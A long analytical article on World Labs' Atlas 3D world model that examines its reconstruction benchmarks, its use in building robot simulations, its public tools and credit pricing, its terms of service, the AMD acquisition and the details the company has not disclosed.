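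Suppose a photograph has ten measured points. Nine are 2 metres away, and the model puts each at 1 unit. The tenth is 20 metres away, and the model puts it at 8 units. If the tester sets one unit to 2 metres, the nine near points are exactly right and the far one is 20% too close, so the average error is 2%.

A least-squares fit instead minimises the squared errors in metres, so the 4-metre error at the far point has the most influence on the result. The fit sets one unit equal to 2.44 metres, which makes the far point almost right but puts the nine near points 22% too far away. The average error becomes 20%, although the model's prediction hasn't changed.

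This example exaggerates the effect, but Chen and colleagues found that switching from a fit that limits the influence of large errors to ordinary least squares raised VGGT-Ω's AbsRel from 6.56% to 10.40%. That 59% increase is much larger than the 12% difference between Atlas and Pi3X. The choice of fit may affect those two models less, because camera poses can supply their scale.

Results also depend on which photographs and distances a test includes. In its depth tests, *LoopVGGT* uses ten frames per scene on several datasets. It counts points up to 80 metres away on ETH3D, but only up to 10 metres on 7-Scenes and NRGBD. For reconstruction on DTU, it uses all 49 views of each object. World Labs says its own test used "sparse input views", which could mean two photographs or twenty.

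Published scores offer some evidence that World Labs ran VGGT-Ω properly. The revised VGGT-Ω paper reports depth errors for the 1-billion-parameter model of 12 thousandths on ETH3D and 11 on NRGBD, and World Labs got 11.4 and 10.5. On 7-Scenes, World Labs got 45.2, compared with 60 in the paper, so its setup, if anything, favored VGGT-Ω on that dataset.

### Results on new scenes

Public datasets can make reconstruction look easier than it is. Chen and colleagues used a handheld laser scanner and three cameras to record 30 new scenes, including museum halls, stairwells, markets and streets. They tested 52 models, including Pi3X and VGGT-Ω, on various tasks, but did not test Atlas.

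The median model's error rose from 6.8% on the public datasets to 23.0% on the new scenes for depth from a single image, and from 12.7% to 21.7% for depth from video. VGGT-Ω had the lowest error on the new scenes in both tasks, at 14.2% for single images and 11.0% for video, so its accuracy can't come only from memorising public tests.

Camera tilt was one cause of the larger errors. One of the three cameras was nearly upright, while the other two looked up and sideways. In the same places, leading models were about twice as accurate with the upright camera. MoGe-3, the best model designed for single images, had an error of 9.8% when the camera tilted less than 15 degrees to the side and 23.5% when it tilted more than 60. Chen and colleagues explain that these models have learned to rely on the ground being at the bottom of a picture and the sky at the top.

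All ten models in the detailed single-image analysis placed surfaces more than 20 metres away too close to the camera. If a photograph includes a wall within arm's reach and a building across a square, rescaling the whole reconstruction to correct the building would also move the wall.

People taking phone photos for Atlas will often create these conditions. Camera poses may help, because they give Atlas each camera's tilt relative to the others and the distances between them. But nobody has published a test of Atlas's accuracy in these conditions. If its error grew by 1.8 times, the typical increase for video depth in *SpatialArena*, it would be about 4.7%, or 19 centimetres at 4 metres.

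As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a reconstruction test of Atlas. *SpatialArena* would be a good first test. For some reconstruction tasks, it already gives models known camera poses along with the photographs, as World Labs did. Its new scenes came out no earlier than 23 November, eleven days after the general release of Atlas, so the version released then can't have trained on them.

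### Large mistakes and unseen surfaces

An average error of 2.5% can include much larger errors at a few points. For example, the average would be 2.5% if 95% of the points had an error of 1% and the rest had an error of 31%. At 4 metres, most of the room would be within 4 centimetres of its true position, but a lamp or a chair leg could be more than a metre out of place. Broad surfaces such as walls and floors fill most of a typical indoor photograph, so a model can get a good average while failing on thin objects.

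Chen and colleagues found this pattern in models that estimate depth from one image. On a dataset of indoor scenes, errors were 2.5 to 4.6 times higher for foliage and railings. World Labs doesn't publish separate results for edges or thin objects. It also scored the predicted points, not the finished splats, so its results don't include any errors Atlas makes when converting points to splats.

The test also scores only points that belong to input pixels, so it leaves out everything Atlas invents. Other reconstruction tests often have the same limit. For the new scenes in *SpatialArena*, Chen and colleagues removed the parts of the laser scan that no camera could see, so that models wouldn't lose marks for leaving them out.

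Testers could check the areas Atlas invents by giving it some photographs of a building and comparing its reconstruction of the parts they don't show with a full laser scan. They would need to report those errors separately from errors on surfaces the photographs show.

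## What does Atlas contribute to robot simulation?

Atlas can provide the surroundings for a robot simulation and generate the colour and depth images that the robot's cameras would record there. The physics and the program that controls the robot have to come from elsewhere. World Labs' launch post shows robots moving through simulated places, but no real robots that learned a task in an Atlas scene.

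Robot developers want simulations because physical trials are slow and can break the robot. Someone has to put the objects back after each trial. If each trial and reset takes a minute, 2,000 trials take about 33 hours. A simulator can run many trials at once, reset instantly and change the lighting each time.

But robots often fail in the real world at tasks they managed in simulation. The simulated floor may have had more grip than the real one, or the robot's camera may never have faced a bright window in simulation. Real-to-Sim is meant to reduce these differences by building the simulation from recordings of a real place or task. A company that wants robots in its warehouse can then test them in a simulation of that warehouse before any robot arrives.

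### What a simulator has to calculate

A robot simulation repeats three calculations:

o_t = g(s_t)

a_t = π(o_t)

s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the state of the simulated world at time t, including the shape and position of everything in it. The function g turns that state into sensor readings o_t. The policy π is the program that chooses the robot's next action a_t based on those readings. The physics function f computes how the action changes the world.

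Atlas can help with g, and with the parts of s that stay still, such as walls and shelves. It doesn't take robot actions as input, so it can't serve as f.

Photographs also leave out much of what f needs. Suppose a robot pushes a box at half a metre a second and lets go. The box slides a distance of

v² / (2 μ g₀)

where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient and g₀ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. With a friction coefficient of 0.3 the box slides 4.2 centimetres, and with 0.5 it slides 2.5. The box looks the same in a photograph either way, but the difference could decide whether it stays on the table.

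Three months before it announced Atlas, World Labs warned in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) that models built to produce convincing images "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot", because they optimise for looks rather than physical accuracy. Atlas also predicts depth, which helps with shape but not with friction or weight.

### Navigation from a phone video

For its navigation demonstration, World Labs filmed two large spaces with a phone and reconstructed each one from 24 frames of its video. It then simulated different kinds of robots following different paths, and Atlas generated the views from cameras on the robots' bodies. World Labs says scanning such spaces usually takes elaborate and expensive equipment.

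The robot's position determines the camera pose. If T_robot is a 4 × 4 matrix for the position and orientation of the robot's body, and T_mount describes where the camera sits on that body, then

T_camera = T_robot T_mount

The simulator calculates the pose of the robot's camera for each frame and gives it to Atlas. A robot's camera moves much less smoothly than a film camera. If a four-legged robot pitches forward by 5 degrees and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the point at the centre of the image moves by 87 pixels.

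Robots also see places from unusual heights. Suppose someone films with a phone 1.5 metres above the floor, 2 metres from a table 75 centimetres high and 1 metre deep that stands against a wall. The tabletop hides the wall behind it between about 37 and 75 centimetres from the floor. A robot with a camera 40 centimetres up sees that strip and the underside of the table. Unless another frame shows them, Atlas has to invent both, including any cables hanging there.

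World Labs doesn't give the size of the spaces, the length of the paths or the error in the generated depth. It also doesn't say whether a policy steered the robots or the team chose their paths in advance. If the paths were preset, the demonstration needs only o_t and is much the same task as generating video along a camera path. In the caption, World Labs claims only that Atlas reconstructs the spaces and "aids in simulating robot navigation".

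World Labs could have measured part of the error with the phone video it already had. A phone video contains far more than 24 frames, so the team could have used Atlas to generate views from the poses of some unused frames and compared them with the real frames. This would have tested views from phone height, but not from the robots' cameras.

Speed matters if developers want to train on generated frames. At 15 frames a second, 2,000 trials of 30 seconds each need 900,000 frames. One real-time stream like those World Labs offers in Frameboy would take nearly 17 hours to produce them. Splats render much faster once they exist, and they are cheaper. By Zhang's account of the public version's prices, a complete splat scene costs as much as 100 frames in Viewfinder. A developer might therefore train a policy mostly on splats and use generated frames only for viewpoints where the splats look poor.

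### Simulating objects that move

World Labs' other robotics demonstration covers manipulation, or handling objects, such as by picking them up or moving them. The simulations include rigid objects, articulated ones with moving parts, and deformable ones that bend or stretch. Developers can vary the objects, their positions, the lighting, the background and the robot's motion.

Each type needs information that Atlas's images and depth maps don't directly provide. To simulate a cupboard, the simulator has to know where the hinge is and how far the door opens. For a cable, it needs the stiffness, or the cable will hang and bend incorrectly. A video of someone opening the cupboard or moving the cable contains clues about these properties, but another program has to turn them into numbers the simulator can use.

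World Labs says Atlas "aids in building" these simulations from a few casual recordings. In the caption underneath, the company uses the stronger word "enables", but it doesn't explain in either place which parts of the process Atlas handles. Atlas could plausibly reconstruct the background, estimate the shapes of objects or produce new backgrounds for variety.

An earlier project with Marble shows more clearly how such work can be divided. World Labs worked with Lightwheel, which makes 3D objects for robot simulators. Marble turned a 360-degree image of a room into a splat scene, and Nvidia software converted the scene into a format that the Isaac Sim simulator could load. The team then added Lightwheel's objects for the robots to handle, which already had the physical properties that a simulator needs, followed by the robots, tasks and scoring rules.

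World Labs lists none of the tools it released in November as specifically for robots, but developers can convert an Atlas splat scene into a mesh and load it into a physics engine as a solid obstacle. They would still have to separate any object that the robot should move, because a robot can't pick up a mug that is part of the same mesh as the table.

### SceniX and the training system

World Labs acquired much of its robotics technology shortly before the Atlas launch. On 21 July, it announced that SceniX, a robotics company co-founded by Columbia University assistant professor Yunzhu Li, was joining it, but didn't disclose a price (World Labs, 2026). *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses the acquisition and why training robots may require a different approach from training language models.

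SceniX had been developing what World Labs calls a Real-to-Sim-to-Real system. It builds a simulation of a real task, trains or tests a policy there, and runs it on a physical robot. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), published a week after the acquisition, describes early results.

The team first records the robot, its sensors, the surroundings, the objects and demonstrations of the task. It uses these recordings to build an interactive simulation, choosing modelling techniques to suit each task. It then checks the simulation by sending the same sequence of movements to the real and simulated robots. Neither robot reacts to what it sees during this check, so if the simulated friction is wrong, a box may slide too far and the next movement will miss it.

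World Labs shows selected videos of matching real and simulated runs for tasks including packing a box, plugging in cables and passing a cube between two robot arms. The text doesn't report how far apart the real and simulated objects ended up.

The team then trained policies entirely in simulation and put them on physical robots. World Labs reports that each of these five ran for an hour without human intervention:

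| Task | Robot |
| --- | --- |
| Routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms | RB-Y1 |
| Sliding, routing, plugging and unplugging a cable | YAM |
| Moving test tubes into tight spaces | Flexiv |
| Picking single markers out of a pile | xArm |
| Picking single pencils out of a dense pile | xArm |

These demonstrations are impressive because cables and piles of thin objects are hard to simulate. Another policy packed boxes with a two-armed ALOHA robot, and also did so under changed lighting.

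World Labs says the policies used "zero real-world training data". This is true of the policy training, but the simulation came from recordings of the real task, including demonstrations. A developer with a new task would have to set it up and record it before training could begin.

It's also hard to turn an hour without intervention into a success rate. A robot can drop a pencil and pick it up again without intervention. Suppose a robot repeats its task every 30 seconds and fails 1% of the time. It would have about a 30% chance of completing all 120 repetitions in an hour without a failure. If the team filmed three such hours, there would be a 66% chance that at least one had no failures. World Labs doesn't say how many repetitions there were or how many runs it made.

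### Does simulation predict real performance?

World Labs also tested whether simulation could be used to identify the better policies before anyone ran them on a robot. The task was passing a cube between the two arms of an ALOHA robot. The team tested checkpoints from different policy designs and several stages of training, running each through 2,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. The cube started inside the region used for training in half of the trials and outside it in the other half.

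According to World Labs, policies that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot, and they tended to fail at similar cube positions in both. The company charts the results but does not state success rates or a correlation coefficient in the text.

World Labs argues that a simulator can be useful without predicting the exact success rate. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation, but 60%, 45% and 30% of the time in reality, the simulator still ranks them correctly. A developer can use it to choose the best policy, but would seriously mislead a customer by saying that the robot works 90% of the time.

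The small number of real trials limits how precisely anyone can check the policies' ranking. Suppose one policy has a true success rate of 80% and another 70%. With 50 real trials each, the worse policy would match or beat the better one about 15% of the time. With 1,000 simulated trials each, this would almost never happen. If the simulated and real rankings disagree about two similar policies, the real ranking may be the wrong one.

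The correlation also depends on the choice of checkpoints. If early ones fail nearly every time and late ones usually succeed, a simulator that separates the two groups will show a high correlation, even if it can't distinguish between the best three. Developers probably need the most help comparing those three, since they can already tell that the early checkpoints are bad.

### Was Atlas part of these experiments?

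World Labs doesn't mention Atlas by name in the July post, which came out five weeks before Atlas launched. The company refers only to a "generative world modeling system" and to environments that world models generated. The system and models could include Marble, an early version of Atlas or software from SceniX.

SceniX had joined only a week earlier, so its team had probably done most of the work beforehand. World Labs could have provided technology before the acquisition, but it doesn't say that it did. The results therefore support the idea of training robots in carefully matched simulations, but they shouldn't count as results for Atlas.

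The Atlas launch post links the term "Real-to-Sim" to the July post, and its manipulation demonstration covers the same three types of object, so World Labs may have added Atlas to the SceniX system by September. Even if it did, the earlier results would show only that the system could work without Atlas, not whether Atlas made it better, cheaper or quicker to set up.

### When the simulated place is wrong

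A mistake in an Atlas scene doesn't always harm a robot's training. If Atlas makes a corridor 10 centimetres too wide, a policy that steers using camera images is trained in a slightly different corridor. Developers often vary their simulations on purpose so that policies don't depend on one exact layout, and for this kind of training an invented room can be as useful as a real one.

The same mistake matters much more when a developer wants to know whether a robot will work in a particular building. If a doorway is 74 centimetres wide but 80 in the simulation, a robot 76 centimetres wide will pass the simulated test and get stuck in the real doorway. Areas that Atlas invents are worse because the error has no obvious limit. If the phone video doesn't show what is around a corner, Atlas might generate level floor where there are stairs going down.

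Handling objects requires more precision. In World Labs' own reconstruction test, Atlas's average error on small objects was 0.86%, or about 5 millimetres at a distance of 60 centimetres. A pencil is only about 7 millimetres thick, so a policy that plans the whole movement from the first image may close the gripper beside it. A policy that keeps checking the pencil's position as the gripper approaches can correct the error.

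A low average error can also hide much larger errors on thin objects such as railings. If Atlas places the railing at the top of a staircase 10 centimetres too far away, a robot that turns safely in the simulation may hit the real railing.

World Labs emphasises that the simulated place and the robot's view of it "come from the same model". This should help them agree, so that a chair in the robot's camera image is also there for the robot to bump into. But both could contain the same error. If Atlas puts a shelf 20 centimetres too far back, it may do the same in the depth images, and the error can't then be detected from inside the simulation, so someone has to measure the real shelf.

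Agreement isn't certain either, because Atlas generates each view separately. The physics engine needs a fixed mesh, and a newly generated image may not match it. Developers could check this by calculating the depth of the mesh from the robot's pose and comparing it with Atlas's depth map:

m = (1/N) Σ [ |d_atlas,i − d_mesh,i| > τ ]

The bracket equals 1 when the two depths at pixel i differ by more than a tolerance τ, and 0 otherwise, so m is the fraction of the N pixels where the difference exceeds the tolerance. A tolerance of 5 centimetres might suit a delivery robot, but an arm that sorts test tubes would need a much smaller one.

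Generated depth images can also be more accurate than real ones. Many depth cameras return no reading for a glass door, or measure the distance to whatever is behind it. If Atlas gives the correct depth for the glass, a policy may learn to rely on readings that the robot's real camera won't provide. World Labs says Atlas generates the data that a robot's sensors "would observe", but it doesn't say whether that includes errors like these.

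Some errors make a simulation harder than the real environment. An uneven mesh could give a flat floor bumps 2 centimetres high, enough to stop a small wheeled robot. Developers can replace the floor with a flat plane if they know the real floor is flat.

### How to test whether Atlas helps

The most direct test would be to train the same policy with and without Atlas scenes, keeping the robot, task and amount of training the same, and compare the results on real robots. One version could train in ordinary simulated rooms, another in rooms reconstructed with a laser scanner, and a third in Atlas reconstructions of those same scanned rooms. If the Atlas version did nearly as well as the scanner version, developers could save a lot of money by using phone videos instead of laser scans.

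*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses real-robot performance to test whether training a policy inside a world model can work better than learning from expert demonstrations or training in a software simulator. It focuses on world models that learn from videos paired with robot actions. These models learn the physics function f along with the images, so the results can't settle whether Atlas's scenes are useful. But the same two comparisons would be the right test for Atlas, because a policy that trained on its scenes and works could have worked just as well without them.

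For manipulation, World Labs could run its Real-to-Sim-to-Real system twice, once with Atlas and once with whatever it used before. It should report the success rates on real robots and the hours of human work, since Atlas would still be valuable if the policies were equally good but the simulation took an afternoon to build instead of a week.

These tests need about 80 real trials per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 60% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting an improvement from 70% to 80% takes about 290 per group. The trials should also cover many places, because a policy might do well in one building for reasons unrelated to Atlas. Thirty trials in each of ten buildings would be much better evidence than 300 trials in the same room.

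## Who can use Atlas now, and who owns it?

Adults in supported countries have been able to use Atlas through a website since 12 November 2026. AMD has agreed to buy World Labs and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year.

World Labs opened access to Atlas in stages. At the launch on 1 September, it invited organisations to apply through a form, and it hasn't named the partners it chose. The public could first try Atlas on 5 November, through the real-time demo Frameboy, but only in scenes World Labs had prepared. People who wanted to use their own pictures still had to join a waiting list for Viewfinder, which was in closed beta. A week later, the company opened Viewfinder to everyone, along with three other tools and a developer interface.

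Zhang tried the website a day after the release and had to verify a phone number. A Chinese number worked, but Zhang advised readers to select the United States or Canada as their region so that everything would run properly.

### The tools

The four tools cover different stages of making a 3D scene. These are the file types that Zhang lists:

| Tool | What the user supplies | What the user gets |
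| --- | --- | --- |
| Viewfinder | JPG, PNG, WEBP or HEIC images | MP4 video, or splats as PLY or SPZ files |
| Chisel | Text, images, documents, web addresses or 3D models | A rough 3D layout, then finished images and splats |
| Relight | A splat scene | The same scene with new lighting and shadows |
| Splats to Mesh | A splat scene | A textured mesh as a GLB file |

Viewfinder is the most direct way to use Atlas. The user uploads pictures, looks at the scene from new positions and sets a camera path for a video. But a generated room may have the wrong layout for the shot, such as a sofa too far from the window or a corridor too narrow for the planned camera move.

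Chisel solves this by fixing the layout first. When it was part of Marble, users placed the boxes and planes themselves. Now they can tell an AI agent what they want, and it builds a plain grey model of the scene. Atlas then adds the materials, light and style. The grey model stays the same, so users can try several styles without moving the walls. According to Zhang's price list, the agent runs on Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

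Relight is useful because splats usually store lighting and colour together. If someone photographs a kitchen at noon, the patch of sunlight on the floor remains when a designer wants to see the room at night. Splats to Mesh produces surfaces that a game engine can use for collisions.

Developers can also call Atlas from their own software. World Labs offers an integration with Blender, a free 3D modelling program. According to *World Labs Atlas for 3D world creation* (Foroudian, 2026), the developer interface supports command-line tools and coding agents, and includes ready-made instructions for tasks such as creating a flythrough. A studio could therefore automate a job that would take many clicks in Viewfinder.

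### What the first users found

Zhang's test is the most detailed public account so far. Zhang tried to repeat one of World Labs' most popular demonstrations, which turns a notebook doodle into a 3D scene that people can walk through. For the test, Zhang had an AI draw a doodle of small houses, a large tree, a smiling sun and a winding path.

Chisel first generated a reference image from the doodle. The agent then built the grey 3D model while Zhang watched. It divided up the buildings, cut doors and windows, added signs and placed cameras. It also corrected objects that were floating or passing through each other. The finished scene had several unobstructed camera positions and a choice of times of day, weather and moods. One click rendered the view from every camera.

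Zhang also built a version of Chongqing, a Chinese city on steep hills, from a one-sentence prompt. This is a good test of the agent because the city needs stairs and streets at different heights. It doesn't test reconstruction, since the aim was a convincing city and not an accurate map of the real one.

The account shows that someone outside World Labs could complete the whole process within a day of the release. But it covers too few scenes to show how often the agent leaves a staircase hanging in the air, or whether the results are good enough for a film.

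Zhang reports that Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, called the release the biggest step in 3D generation and reconstruction since generative AI took off. a16z is an investor in World Labs, so his assessment isn't independent. In mid-November, World Labs' community showcase still described its projects as built with Marble.

### How the public version compares with the September demonstrations

The public tools include most of what World Labs showed in September, but it's unclear whether users can make the one-minute 1440p video. In its summary of Viewfinder, World Labs promises camera paths but doesn't give a maximum length or resolution. Foroudian writes that Atlas can render "up to one minute at 1440p", but this matches World Labs' September description of the model, and Foroudian doesn't report making such a video. Until someone does, it's best to treat the figure as the model's limit,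 which the website may not match.

Viewfinder accepts up to 64 images, more than the 24 phone frames the robot navigation demonstration used for each space. A developer could upload similar frames and set a camera path at the height of a robot's camera.

That would reproduce the colour images from the demonstration but not the depth. Viewfinder generates depth for its own display, but Zhang doesn't list depth maps among the export formats. The developer could export splats and calculate depth from them, but the calculated depth would include any errors from making the splats.

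There is no separate tool for the bullet-time videos either, so users would have to upload the synchronised frames to Viewfinder and edit the resulting camera move into the original footage themselves.

The public version does have one major feature that the September launch lacked, which is Viewfinder's live view.

### What a job costs

World Labs charges in credits, and new users get 10,000 of them for free. Zhang reported these prices:

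| Job | Credits |
| --- | --- |
| One frame in Viewfinder | 50 |
| One set of Chisel renders, covering all cameras | About 160 |
| One million tokens of output from the Chisel agent | 10,000 |
| One complete splat scene | 5,000 |

The free credits are enough for 200 frames or two splat scenes. In Chisel, the agent can easily use more credits than the renders. If it writes 200,000 tokens while building and revising a scene, that uses 2,000 credits, as much as 12 sets of renders.

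Dollar prices are harder to give. Foroudian wrote five days after the release that World Labs had not published full prices or subscription plans on its website, and told businesses to check the rates inside the application. Two sources give a rough idea of what a credit is worth. World Labs' *Pricing*, which covers the Marble developer interface, sets a rate of 1,250 credits to the dollar. Foroudian also mentions an unverified price of $5 for a full splat scene, which would mean 1,000 credits to the dollar.

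Suppose an interior designer has 20 photographs of a living room and wants a 3D scene to show a client. The designer generates 20 more views to fill the gaps, then makes the splats:

20 × 50 + 5,000 = 6,000 credits

That is $4.80 at Marble's rate or $6 at the other rate. It doesn't include conversion to a mesh, which costs developers 3,500 credits, or $2.80, on Marble. A standard Marble world made from several images costs 1,600 credits, or $1.28, so Atlas is probably several times more expensive. Even $6 is much less than the cost of an hour of a 3D artist's time.

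Video could cost much more. If World Labs charges the full 50 credits for every frame, a one-minute video at 24 frames a second costs

60 × 24 × 50 = 72,000 credits

or between $58 and $72. The free credits would run out after about 8 seconds. A user who needs more than about 4 seconds of video would then save money by buying the splat scene for 5,000 credits and rendering the camera path in other software, as long as the splats look good enough.

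The actual price of video may be lower, because the 50 credits could apply only to the still views users generate while building a scene. Foroudian repeats another unverified figure, $0.50 for a minute of real-time exploration. At 15 frames a second, that is about a twentieth of a cent per frame, roughly a ninetieth of the price of a Viewfinder frame if a splat scene costs $5. Even allowing for the live version's greater speed, a gap that large suggests World Labs charges for frames in more than one way.

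### Who owns the results?

World Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) treat free and paid users very differently. This version dates from January and was still on the company's website three days before the Atlas release. The terms cover Marble's website and its successors, but World Labs can change them at any time, so Atlas users should check the current version.

Under the January terms, World Labs keeps the rights to anything a free user generates, apart from the user's own material in it. The user gets a licence for personal, non-commercial use, which World Labs can withdraw. Paid users own their output and may sell it.

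Whether a scene can be used commercially depends on the type of account at the time it is generated. If the designer makes the living room scene with free credits and then upgrades, the scene remains non-commercial. To use it commercially, they would have to generate it again, and the new room might differ wherever the photographs leave gaps.

The terms also let World Labs train its models on users' uploads. Paid users can opt out, but this doesn't remove their pictures from models already trained. Free users can't withdraw permission unless the law gives them that right. Uploads may also be visible to other people, which is a good reason not to test the free version with photographs of a client's home.

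One clause forbids using the service to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking", which could hinder independent research. It appears under the heading "Competitive Restrictions", so it may be aimed only at rival companies, but the wording doesn't clearly exempt universities. A group that wanted to run Atlas on *Orbia* or *SpatialArena* would be wise to ask for permission first.

Another clause bans any use that could make World Labs' service, or a system that includes it, count as "high-risk" under the European Union's AI Act. That category includes some safety components of machines and some police uses. A company that tests a warehouse robot in an Atlas scene may be unaffected, but one that builds Atlas into the robot's safety system could break the terms. But the same document elsewhere seems to allow high-risk uses with "appropriate safeguards", so a robotics company would need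 legal advice or a separate contract.

### What happened to Marble

World Labs now gives Marble less prominence but hasn't announced that it will close. Its list of posts up to 12 November includes none about the Atlas-powered version of Marble that the company promised in September. The list describes Atlas as the company's next-generation model.

Just before the release, the developer link on the company's website led to the platform for Marble's World API. By 16 November, it led to the Atlas developer site, and the main button was for building with Atlas. Marble then appeared mainly in the showcase and in a slogan at the bottom of the page, "Build the future with Marble", above a button for learning about Atlas.

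Companies that built products on the World API after January may eventually have to switch from Marble to Atlas, which works differently. Marble's interface first turns text, photographs or video into a single panorama, then turns the panorama into a 3D world. The panorama can't include the back of a sofa, even if one of the customer's photographs shows it, whereas Atlas can use all the photographs. Customers who only need an attractive imaginary room may still prefer Marble for its lower price, for as long as World Labs offers it.

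### The sale to AMD

World Labs signed the agreement with AMD on 26 September 2026 and announced it two days later. The price was about $8.2 billion in AMD stock, more than six times the roughly $1.2 billion World Labs had raised from investors, including AMD. Under the agreement, Fei-Fei Li is to become an executive vice president and chief scientist at AMD.

World Labs said the purpose of the sale was "accelerating the future of AI research and compute". The sale suits World Labs, which needs a great deal of computing power for training and live sessions. AMD sells GPUs, so it benefits if world models become popular and run well on its chips. World Labs ran RTFM on an Nvidia chip, so its engineers may have to adapt their software if AMD wants Atlas to run on AMD hardware.

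It isn't certain that the $8.2 billion sale has closed. In early November, the "Join Us" link on World Labs' website led to the company's careers page. By 16 November, it led to AMD's. Companies usually keep their hiring separate until a merger is complete, partly because US antitrust law limits how far they can combine before then, so the new link suggests that the sale had closed or was about to. But the link is weak evidence, and World Labs' list of posts up to 12 November includes no announcement of a closing.

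For now, users deal with World Labs under its own name, but the change of owner could affect what happens to their pictures. The January terms allow World Labs to pass on its licence for user uploads to others, which could include AMD. Paid users can opt out of having their photographs used for training before that happens, but free users can't.

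## What has World Labs not disclosed about Atlas?

World Labs appears to have released Atlas to the public without a technical paper, a parameter count or a list of its training data. Outsiders can test what the model produces, but they can't determine from those tests what data it was trained on or how much computing power the training took.

| Item | September launch | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
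| Technical paper | A short technical section in the launch post | None on World Labs' list of posts |
| Model card | None in the post | None on the list of posts or linked from the homepage |
| Parameter count | No figure | No public figure apparent |
| Training compute | No figure | No public figure apparent |
| Training data | "A large diverse corpus of multimodal data" | No fuller description apparent |
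| Code or weights | None | Website and developer interface, with no download of the model on the homepage |
| Evaluation code and outputs | Summary scores only | None on the list of posts |
| Known failures | No list, though Justin Johnson said motion needed work | One limit in Viewfinder, reported by Zhang, but no general list apparent |
| Safety measures | None in the post | General usage rules, with nothing specific to Atlas apparent |

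A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it fails. In late November, World Labs' list of posts had no title that looked like a model card's. Some of the missing details may be in the developer documentation, which Zhang says users can open from inside Chisel.

The release did show how long Atlas takes, which Johnson had left open at launch. Zhang waited about a minute for each new view in Viewfinder and about 15 minutes for a complete splat scene.

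### What outsiders can't establish

World Labs hasn't disclosed Atlas's parameter count, so it's hard to say why Atlas did well at 3D reconstruction. World Labs credits a new design, but size could explain much of the result. The 10-billion-parameter version of VGGT-Ω, which isn't public, had about the same errors as Atlas on two datasets. Atlas's design may offer no advantage in accuracy if Atlas is equally large, but it's probably very good if Atlas has a tenth as many parameters.

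World Labs has not listed Atlas's training data, so it is unclear what kind of data the model learned from or whether that data overlaps with the test scenes. In johnsutor's thread, a World Labs customer suspected that the company uses existing 3D models, because a vendor had named World Labs as a client in a webinar. Training mostly on scenes built from 3D models would give Atlas an advantage on NRGBD's computer-generated rooms, where its error was half that of its closest rival. That advantage can't fully explain Atlas's results, since it did equally well on the real scenes in ETH3D.

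World Labs may also have trained Atlas on users' pictures, since its *Privacy Policy* and terms both allow training on them. Marble had been open to the public for almost ten months when World Labs announced Atlas, but the company hasn't said whether it used Marble users' photographs to train Atlas.

Because Atlas runs on World Labs' servers, the company can also change the model at any time. Its January terms require developers to move to new versions of the interface by its deadlines. A researcher who measures Atlas's accuracy in December may be unable to repeat the test in March, even with the same photographs. If the weights were downloadable, anyone could keep the version they tested.

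World Labs could make its camera test much more informative, without releasing the model, by publishing the videos and the intended camera paths. Other researchers could then measure the path errors with software and ask new raters to judge the same pairs. Until then, most direct comparisons will come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Zhang reports that Hang Chu of Viggle, a competitor, has already posted a side-by-side comparison of Atlas and Viggle's JST-2. Chu emphasises that JST-2 generates 3D content directly, and questions the extra steps and time that Atlas needs to turn views into splats.

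### Failures that users have found

Users have started to compile the list of failures that World Labs has not published. One commenter in johnsutor's thread noticed dominoes "appearing and disappearing into thin air" in a launch video. In an article about the launch, Zhang warned that shapes drift and textures flicker more noticeably as the camera moves further from the original pictures and the path gets longer. These reports don't establish how often such failures happen, which a studio would want to know before deciding whether to use Atlas.

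Zhang tested the released version and found that Viewfinder users have to move the camera away from its original position before they can render a new view. Turning it on the spot isn't enough. Zhang attributes this to depth estimation, which needs a change of position.

The restriction is odd because turning on the spot doesn't require depth, and World Labs included pans in its own camera test. The restriction may therefore come from Viewfinder, which uses depth to build its 3D display, rather than from Atlas. If World Labs published a list of Atlas's limits, developers would know whether they need to work around this one in their own software.

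### The scaling claim

World Labs says it has "strong evidence" that Atlas will keep improving with scale. While developing Atlas, it trained a series of increasingly large models, with more training compute (the total amount of calculation) for each. It reports that "each new level of compute unlocked new model capabilities". The launch post doesn't include a graph of these results, and World Labs doesn't say how many models it trained, how large they were or how well each one did.

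The claim is plausible, since language and image models have improved in the same way. But anyone deciding whether to pay for a larger Atlas needs to know how quickly the errors fall and where they level off. Researchers often describe this with a curve:

L(C) = L∞ + a C^(−b)

L is the model's error on unseen test scenes, and C is the training compute. a sets the scale of the curve, and b determines how quickly the error falls as compute increases. L∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited compute.

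Suppose World Labs had trained three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and their reconstruction errors were 4.0%, 3.2% and 2.7% (invented figures). A curve with a floor of 1.87% fits all three exactly, and a curve with no floor fits each to within 0.06 percentage points. At a thousand times the compute of the largest model, the first curve predicts an error of 2.1% and the second predicts 1.5%, and the three results can't show which is right.

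The word "unlocked" is also hard to interpret, because steady progress can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a one-minute video succeeds only if all 60 seconds are free of visible mistakes. If each second independently has a 95% chance of being free of mistakes, about 5% of videos succeed. At 99% per second, 55% succeed, and at 99.9%, 94% do. A developer might well say that the best of these models had unlocked minute-long video, even though the chance of a mistake per second had fallen steadily.

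World Labs may also have changed more than the compute. A team usually cleans its data and fixes its code over months of development. If the larger models had better data, some of their improvement would have come from that.

A convincing scaling plot would show the error on unseen scenes for at least five or six models with the same design and data mix. Each point would include the model's parameter count, amount of training data and compute. Every model would get the same input photographs and number of denoising steps, and repeating a few training runs would show how much the results vary by chance. The best evidence would be a prediction of the largest model's error, made from the smaller models' results before training of the largest began.

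World Labs could publish such a plot without revealing Atlas's size, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, but showed the compute of smaller models as a fraction of GPT-4's and how closely their results predicted GPT-4's final error on one internal test.

### What other developers publish

Developers of similar systems vary widely in how much they disclose. Tencent published a technical report on HY-World 2.0 in April 2026. Wang and colleagues published a paper on VGGT-Ω that lists parameter counts and training datasets, and the code and weights of the smaller model are public. When the developers replaced a checkpoint, this openness let researchers see which results the change affected and run the new version.

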